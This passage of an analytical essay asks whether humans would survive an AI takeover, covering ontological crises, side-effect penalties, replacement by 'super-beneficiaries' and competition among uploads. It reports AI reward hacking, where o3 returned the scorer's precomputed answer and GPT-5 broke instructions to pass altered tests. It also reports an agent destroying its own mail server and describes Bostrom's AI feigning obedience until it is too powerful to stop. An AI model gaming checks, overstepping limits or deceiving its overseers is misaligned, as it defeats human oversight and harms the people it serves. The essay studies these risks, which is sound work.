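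de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied what happens when an agent replaces its model of the world. He gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its goal depends on the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it may no longer be able to say which states satisfy the goal.

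He proposes that the agent translate states in the new model into states in the old one. Let U be the function that assigns a value to each state in the old model. The agent looks for a function φ that gives, for each state in the new model, a probability for each state in the old one. It then values the new state at the average of U, weighted by those probabilities. The agent chooses φ together with a translation in the other direction, searching for the pair that lets each model predict the other's behaviour and sensor readings as accurately as possible.

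de Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the method matched the two ends with the two ends and split the new middle position about evenly between the old middle positions. The agent still valued only the right-hand end, which seems correct. But de Blanc considers the method ad hoc, and it needs too much computation for large models.

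The same method could lead an AI to value a stored scan of a person as much as the living person. Suppose the AI's old model has only two states for each person, alive with a value of 1 and dead with a value of 0. Its new model adds a third, stored as a scan. A stored person is inactive like a dead one, but resembles a living one in that the AI could start them again. If φ matches "stored" with "alive" at a probability of 50%, the AI values storing someone half as much as keeping them alive. At 100%, it would store everyone to save even a small amount of resources. De Blanc's method would choose the probability by how well it predicts events, without considering whether storage is good for the person.

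An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to what it senses, since its sensors stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because a reward signal is only a proxy for what designers want, and the agent may manipulate it. Developers can make the goal harder to fake by defining it over the agent's model of the world, but it may then lose its meaning when that model changes.

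### Rebuilding what the AI values

An AI may know exactly who the existing people are and still prefer to make something else. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares an AI that cares slightly about something like humans to people who decide to preserve nature. He thinks those people might well make deep changes, such as ending the suffering of wild animals or adjusting the landscape to their taste, which would produce an imitation of nature. He expects such an AI to similarly produce an optimised imitation of humanity.

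A commenter in another online discussion applied this to most things people value. If someone who loves their country's culture as a whole could rewrite every detail of it, they would probably change so much that others who loved it would be appalled. People who love dogs might make them more obedient and less messy. On this view, people who value something complicated usually value only some of its features, and anyone able to rebuild it can keep those and change the rest.

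Suppose the AI wants as much as possible of some quality it associates with humans. Each living person has one unit of it, while an engineered creature has two units and needs only a thousandth of the resources. The AI would get 2,000 times as much of the quality from the same resources by making the creatures, so it would use everything it devotes to this goal to make them. Devoting more resources to the goal, even 20 galaxies instead of one star, would not help people.

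Christiano disputed this picture of caring in the discussion of Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He argued that humans care a little about actual cows getting what those cows want, in addition to having tastes about cows that "highly optimized cow-shaped objects" could satisfy better. One commenter expected an AI to abandon this kind of concern if it thought hard about it, because it would see no reason to favour existing minds over better ones it could create. If the AI cared about anything humanlike, the commenter thought it would be a "superstimuli-human-ideal", an exaggerated version of whatever had appealed to it in people.

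Another commenter hated factory farming enough to spend a large share of their own resources on ending it, yet would not mind a future with no chickens. This is consistent with Christiano's view, because someone can leave living chickens in peace without wanting more to hatch. But an AI with the same attitude towards humans might let existing people live out their lives while preventing any more births.

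Friendship is the clearest exception to the argument about rebuilding, because few people would want to take a friend apart and make a more appealing one. The commenter who gave the example of culture agreed, but attributed this to thousands of years in which people could object to receiving the wrong kind of care and make others change. The commenter expected AI training to involve much less of this correction. That is a fair worry about how an AI acquires its values, but an AI that has learned to care about people as friends would not need to go through that history itself.

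### Respect for what people want

Christiano's alternative requires the AI to respect people's wishes rather than know what is good for them. One participant in the same discussion thought this could be a fairly simple goal. The AI would do what each person would mean by "doing right by me," so the people themselves would supply the details. The participant added that if the AI judged that it might misunderstand a group of aliens, it could leave them alone.

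Soares doubted that the goal was simple. He thought humans who met an alien species could easily ruin it by granting its wishes, because the aliens might gain power before they had the wisdom to use it. He compared the aliens to teenagers who might permanently commit themselves to a bad philosophy if they could. He also asked whether an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

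These are real difficulties for an AI that wants to give people a wonderful future, but they matter less for survival, because babies grow up and teenagers change their minds if nobody intervenes. An AI that respected people's freedom to run their own lives could get many details wrong without killing anyone, as long as it stopped when people objected. Soares said the exchange had made him think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them rather than kill them.

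### Penalties for changes that cannot be undone

If nobody can write down everything worth preserving, developers might instead train an AI to avoid changes it cannot reverse. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability. It compares the current state of the world, c, with a baseline, b, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. For each possible state s, R(x; s) is a number from 0 to 1 that shows how easily the agent could get from x to s. The penalty is the average over all states of

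max(0, R(b; s) − R(c; s)).

Even if the designers never mention vases, the agent gets a large penalty for breaking one, because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Moving the vase brings only a small penalty, since the agent can move it back.

The following year, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced attainable utility preservation. Their method gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power. In small grid worlds, the method worked even when the extra goals were chosen at random. Turner and two colleagues then tested it in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce complicated patterns. There, one random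 extra goal was enough to prevent many side effects.

In 2022, Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues shifted the focus from the agent to others in its world, with an agent that considers how well other agents will be able to do after it acts. All of this research used simulated worlds far simpler than the real one, and none of the methods was designed for language models.

These penalties were not designed for an AI that can store scans, so whether they would protect people from one is a matter of inference. Suppose an AI destroys a person's body but keeps a scan from which it could rebuild the person in a year, and each day of delay multiplies a state's reachability, R, by 0.99999. A state in which the person is alive then has a reachability of 0.99999³⁶⁵, or about 0.996. If the baseline reachability is 1, the AI loses only about 0.004 for that state, compared with 1 if it had killed the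 person without keeping a scan.

Relative reachability would therefore treat the destruction of a body as almost completely reversible, even if the AI never rebuilt anyone, because the penalty depends on what the AI could do. The penalty also weakens as the AI's technology improves. Attainable utility preservation has a similar gap, because an AI that can recreate people at any time has lost hardly any ability to achieve goals that involve them.

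Designers could close the gap by treating an unbroken life as part of the state of the world. Killing someone would then be a permanent loss, because nothing the AI did later could make that life unbroken again. But this builds a particular view of survival into the measure, and a general penalty was appealing because it avoided such choices.

The approach of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggests a better repair, counting only what people can do without the AI's help. Someone in storage can do nothing unless the AI restarts them, so storage would score as badly as death, and so would sedation. People left alone on a habitable Earth would keep most of their abilities.

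### Whether an AI that understands survival would want it

Many of these examples date from when researchers pictured programmers writing an AI's goals in code. Language models are instead trained on millions of descriptions of life, death and loss. If someone asked a current model whether people sedated in racks had survived in the sense that matters to them, it would very probably answer no. Long before such models existed, a commenter in *Superintelligence 12* considered a related case, in which people tell an AI to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. The commenter argued that an AI unable to understand "without killing" would be no more likely to understand "make ten paperclips".

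This is a good answer to the claim that developers must list everything people value. *Complexity of value*, an entry by Yudkowsky, describes an AI that must do the right thing "without further looking at humans", so its preferences would have to contain a large amount of data. A model that has learned from human writing already has much of that data and can get the rest through questions to people. Danaher also mentions Richard Loosemore's criticism that the danger of literal-minded AI assumes a kind of system nobody has to build.

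*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) starts from a version of Yudkowsky's premise but reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. It argues that values are too complex and implicit to express as a mathematical utility function, because evolution produced them at different times for different situations, but that language models can learn them from texts and human feedback. It also argues that AI does not value survival or growth at others' expense, because it has no biological drive to maintain itself. But an AI could still seek resources for some other purpose, as Bostrom's paperclip maker does.

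An AI can also know what people mean without wanting it. Bostrom replies to the objection about understanding that the AI may understand its programmers perfectly well, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It might even study their intentions to appear obedient until it is too powerful to stop.

Experiments with coding tasks show a mild form of this gap. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and returned that. Yet when METR asked about such cheating, o3 answered that users would not want it.

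*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured similar behaviour in programming tasks. The researchers altered the automatic tests so that a program could pass only by violating the written instructions. On one set of these tasks, GPT-5 violated the instructions to pass the tests about three quarters of the time. The instructions were clear, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation.

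A case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) is different, because the AI seems to have understood too little. An agent was trying to protect a secret for someone other than its owner. It could have asked that person to change their password, but instead it destroyed its own mail server, apparently without realising that its owner wouldn't be able to use it either. *Agents of Chaos* compares this with early rule-based AI, which needed countless explicit rules about what each action would and wouldn't change. A model may explain what a word means and still miss the consequences of its own actions.

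These results are only indirect evidence about human survival. Developers reward coding models for passing tests, which gives the models a strong incentive to satisfy the test itself. Nobody trains models by scoring how many people they keep alive. Concern for people might instead come from all of a model's training, including its many examples of decent behaviour, and be harder to satisfy with a trick. But developers also shape that concern by rewarding answers that look caring to a person or another model, so an AI could learn to appear caring without being so.

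Developers have some influence over whether a model acts on what it understands. Zhong and colleagues found that stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating in some versions of their test. After a takeover, the AI would have to act on its understanding without such instructions from developers.

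## Whether preserved minds would later be changed or replaced

Even if an AI understands what people mean by survival, uploads everyone faithfully and runs the uploads together with their families, the hardware could still be used for other things. Moravec guessed that a human mind would fit into 10¹⁵ bits, and that its simulated body and surroundings would need a thousand times as much. An artificial mind of equal intelligence can do without these, so perhaps a thousand of them would fit into the storage needed for one person. Whoever controls the hardware could get more out of it by trimming the uploads or replacing them. They might do this to compete with others, or because they think other minds would benefit more from the same resources.

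### How competition could wear people down

In Moravec's market for memory and processing time, an uploaded human mind has to picture other programs as animals or demons and sums of money as gold coins, which slows down every deal. Moravec compares such a person to a diver in a heavy suit among dolphins. A few might make a living from "human-flavored art." Others would replace their simulated bodies, and the parts of their minds that interpret the senses, with a simpler program that produces only the details they notice. Later they would buy better ways of thinking from the AIs. Nobody forces them to make these changes, but each one makes it easier to earn a living.

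Copying could transform the population even if nobody edited their own mind. Hanson gives the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who agrees to be copied if the copy would earn enough to find life worth living. The copy can borrow the money for its hardware, so she can keep making copies until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest she would accept. If even a few lawyers think this way, wages will collapse and much of the profession will consist of copies of whoever accepts the lowest pay. Lenders speed this up by looking for capable people who will work hard for very little.

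Small differences in earnings are enough for streamlined minds to replace ordinary uploads if the process repeats. Suppose the number of computers is fixed and minds get computers each round in proportion to what they earned in the previous round. A streamlined mind earns 10% more than an ordinary upload and starts as one in a million. After 145 rounds, its copies make up half the population, and after another 145, ordinary uploads are down to one in a million. If a round lasts a month, this takes about 24 years.

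In 1967, Sol Spiegelman and colleagues gave a virus's RNA the enzyme that copies it and repeatedly moved samples into fresh solution. The RNA no longer had to infect anything, so shorter strands that left out the unnecessary genes multiplied faster. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its original length. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) draws a parallel with AIs, suggesting that those free to ignore human life and property might outcompete those that protect people, then recycle human settlements as raw materials. Unlike RNA, uploads and AIs could foresee what selection would do to them and agree on rules to prevent it.

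Without such rules, uploads might lose much of what they valued about their lives:

| What uploads might lose | Why it might not pay | Who raises it |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated body | It uses most of the storage and slows down work | Moravec |
| Leisure that doesn't make them more productive | The time could earn money for more copies | Hanson |
| Fear of deletion | It makes them turn down risky but profitable work | Hanson |
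| The wish for children | A copied adult can start work at once | Hanson |
| Their own skills and judgement | Specialised programs do each task better | Bostrom |

The last row comes from Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagines uploads who hire outside programs to do their arithmetic, then to put their thoughts into words, and finally to make decisions about their lives. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. If the specialised programs aren't conscious, the result could be a very advanced economy with no conscious beings to enjoy it. Bostrom also considers a future in which minds stay conscious but do nothing except work, because play and friendship give them no competitive advantage.

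Such workers might still enjoy their lives. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against judging their lives by how we would feel if we worked constantly and never saw our families. Employers would copy whoever worked best, so the workers' happiness would depend on whether happy minds were more productive than miserable ones. Nobody knows whether they would be if employers could copy and edit them.

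All this changes which minds are common, but it need not destroy any particular person. Hanson thinks an upload who refused to make copies could live almost forever and grow richer, while uploads like her became a shrinking share of the population. She would be in danger only if she couldn't pay for her hardware. In Hanson's scenario, uploads can earn wages because nobody has yet built AI as capable as a human, and he says his predictions may no longer apply once somebody does. After an AI takeover, uploads would face cheaper and more capable competitors from the start, so they would probably have to live off their property or depend on the AIs' goodwill.

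Moravec thought people who disappeared might reappear in the thoughts of later minds. A powerful enough mind could recall a past person in such detail that the person would be "as alive there as anywhere", though it might alter the scene for artistic reasons. That would be little comfort to someone who wanted to go on with their own life, since the later mind would decide which parts to replay.

### Minds that gain more from the same resources

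An AI without competitors might still replace people because it cared about well-being. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Nozick meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require us to give such a creature everything. Shulman and Bostrom argue that AI could create such beings in several ways.

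The simplest way to get more life from the same energy is to make minds that use less of it. In one example, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 times as much life, so the energy that sustains eight billion people could sustain 960 billion digital minds. Faster hardware could also give each mind thousands of years of experience in a calendar year, though this would use more hardware and power.

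Digital minds might also feel better than people ever can. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave us stronger pains than pleasures because an animal can lose its whole future in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal helps it nearly as much. Designers could make digital minds' pleasures as intense as the worst pains and keep boredom from dulling them. If well-being means getting what you want, designers could also provide it by creating minds with wishes that are easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

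Uploaded people would share some of these advantages, since they could run on the same efficient hardware. But their brains would still not be designed to produce well-being efficiently. Much of the cortex processes detailed vision, for example, yet blind people seem just as conscious as anyone else. Shulman and Bostrom also think it would be a coincidence if minds of human size produced the most well-being per unit of resources. If well-being grows more slowly than the resources a mind uses, many tiny minds would be better, and if it grows faster, a few enormous ones would be. An AI could try to make the uploads more efficient by redesigning them, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes might destroy people's identity or other things they value about being human.

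Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on a simple utilitarian view, we ought to give everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it is no longer useful. An AI could reach this conclusion without ill will, and the more it cared about well-being in general, the more determined it would be to replace people.

One alternative is a "person-affecting" view, which the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up by saying that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people." An AI that held this view would have no reason to create super-beneficiaries for their own sake. But the view stops protecting humans once such beings exist, because they then have claims too. After an AI takeover, billions of AIs might already exist, and if they were conscious, some could be super-beneficiaries.

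Even fair ways of sharing income could leave people with too little to live on. If the AIs paid every mind the same basic income and digital minds multiplied quickly, the payment would fall to what a digital mind needs, which is far less than a biological human needs. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if the AIs instead spent the money where it does the most good, they might fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Uploads would do better than people with bodies, but worse than minds designed to use fewer resources.

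These arguments hold only if digital minds can have well-being. An AI that doubted this would have no reason to replace biological people with digital minds, though it would also have less reason to value uploads.

### Whether humans would spare an alien planet

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* responded to someone else's calculation of how much computing could be done with the matter that keeps one person alive. The commenter thought that if this was a good reason for an AI to get rid of biological humans, it was also a good reason for humans to do so. They suspected that they and many others would, after enough reflection, prefer a universe without biological humans, and called the idea "kind of heretical."

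Greenblatt answered with his question about the aliens who want to keep their planet. If an AI that preferred super-beneficiaries had the respect for existing beings that he expects humans to show, it would treat people's objections as a reason to stop.

One commenter replied that humans would care about the aliens' wishes but might upload them anyway, because the planet's matter could then simulate vastly more aliens or humans. The commenter also expected humans to stop the aliens from building a superintelligence. If the aliens would reject being uploaded even on reflection, Greenblatt would count it as killing them, though the humans might believe they had done them a favour. But the commenter overstates the planet's value. A planet like the Earth has very little mass compared with its star, and humans with billions of galaxies could simulate as many aliens as they liked elsewhere.

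Christiano describes a similar case in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Aliens are waiting for humans to arrive, and one of them hopes the humans will let them carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another expects the humans to have strong opinions about alien society and to change it in ways the aliens would find as bad as murder. Christiano agrees with the first alien. He thinks respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their right to run their own lives.

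One commenter expected an AI to stop favouring existing minds if it thought hard enough, and predicted much the same about themselves. Christiano doubted that humans would "collectively stamp out 99% of their kindness" to existing beings if they had time to reflect. Even if they did, the remaining 1% could be far more than his argument needs.

Someone else argued that agents who begin with any kindness would steer their own reflection away from conclusions that horrified them. The commenter who had made the prediction replied that a change of values rarely horrifies the person going through it. They gave the example of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their resources. Some had reasoned their way to hedonistic utilitarianism, and the commenter found that reasoning horrifying, though they evidently did not. The reply raises a serious problem for any hope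 that depends on what an AI will conclude after thinking for a very long time. But it doesn't show which way the AI's values would change, and a firm rule against harming existing people might survive.

The comparison also treats humanity as making a single decision. If 1,000 independent groups could reach the alien planet, and each had a 99.9% chance of leaving it alone, the chance that they all would is about 37%. The aliens would need some way to stop the few groups that wouldn't.

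### A single power or enforceable property

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom proposes countering the pressures of competition with a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a world government or an AI. It could tax minds that only work and multiply and support those that live in ways worth preserving, so that an upload would no longer have to give up its simulated body to compete.

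A singleton has to control every place where competitors could grow. If it sends probes to distant galaxies, it can't supervise them closely, because messages take millions of years to arrive. It would have to build its rules into the probes before launch and make sure every later generation kept them.

An AI that takes over alone may end the competition Moravec describes, but it also has to want to protect people, or it could still replace them with minds it prefers. If several AIs shared power instead, the rivalry that made them hurry during the takeover might continue afterwards.

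Hanson relies on property rights. Wages fall as uploads multiply, but total wealth grows, so people who own shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer. Their income only has to cover their own living expenses, so they don't have to keep up with the fastest-growing minds. An upload that used 20 watts could live on a very small holding, especially if it owned its power supply and didn't have to outbid richer minds for electricity.

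But somebody has to enforce those rights. Hanson compares uploads refusing to pay their debts to short people rising up to kill all the tall ones, which short people don't do because they might be the next victims and many of them have tall friends. He therefore recommends letting uploads live and work among ordinary people, and thinks treating them as property would be especially unwise. This is a good argument about how to prevent a revolt, but after an AI takeover the revolt has already succeeded. People's property would then be safe only if the AIs chose to respect it or feared that taking it would weaken the rules protecting them from each other.

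Hanson's other proposal is to tax uploads and their copies and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. He notes that if you count each copy separately, this taxes the poor to pay the relatively rich. The tax might not last if the copies could vote, since they would soon be the majority.

### A protected share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For someone who cares only about total well-being, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For humans, it may be more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make total resources so large. On Ord's estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies, 0.01% is two million galaxies, and a share 100,000 times smaller would still be 20 galaxies.

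They recommend the compromise partly because the moral theory that favours super-beneficiaries might be wrong, and partly because it could help the two sides avoid conflict. The second reason would be much weaker after a takeover, because humans could do little to threaten the AI. An AI that was certain its goal was to maximise total well-being would see giving up two million galaxies as an enormous loss. It would be more likely to accept the compromise if it was unsure what was right, or if it wanted to keep a promise.

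Uploaded humans could use up even a generous share of resources by copying themselves. If each upload used 20 watts, the Sun's entire output could run about 2 × 10²⁵ of them. Eight billion uploads that doubled in number every month would reach that limit in a little over four years. After that, each upload would have to use less power, or some would have to stop running. Humans would therefore need limits on copying within their own territory.

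Shulman and Bostrom think such limits could be fair. They imagine a machine that lets people turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Governments would probably restrict its use, for example by requiring parents to set aside enough money to support each child first. If people could copy themselves, a person might also have to share a single vote with all their copies, so that nobody could win an election by copying themselves.

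The share would also have to last. A one-in-a-million chance each year that the AIs would take it back would add up to a 50% chance of losing it within about 700,000 years. That is a very long time for people now alive, particularly if their minds run faster than they do today, but it is short compared with how long the stars will last.

To make the arrangement more stable, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve it and would design their successors to want the same. They ask whether it is acceptable to shape minds so precisely that they are sure to agree, and compare this with how parents try to pass on their values. They also note that societies already protect some groups that are expensive to support, such as elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal family. But people would have to create these minds before a takeover,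 because afterwards the AI would decide what its successors wanted.
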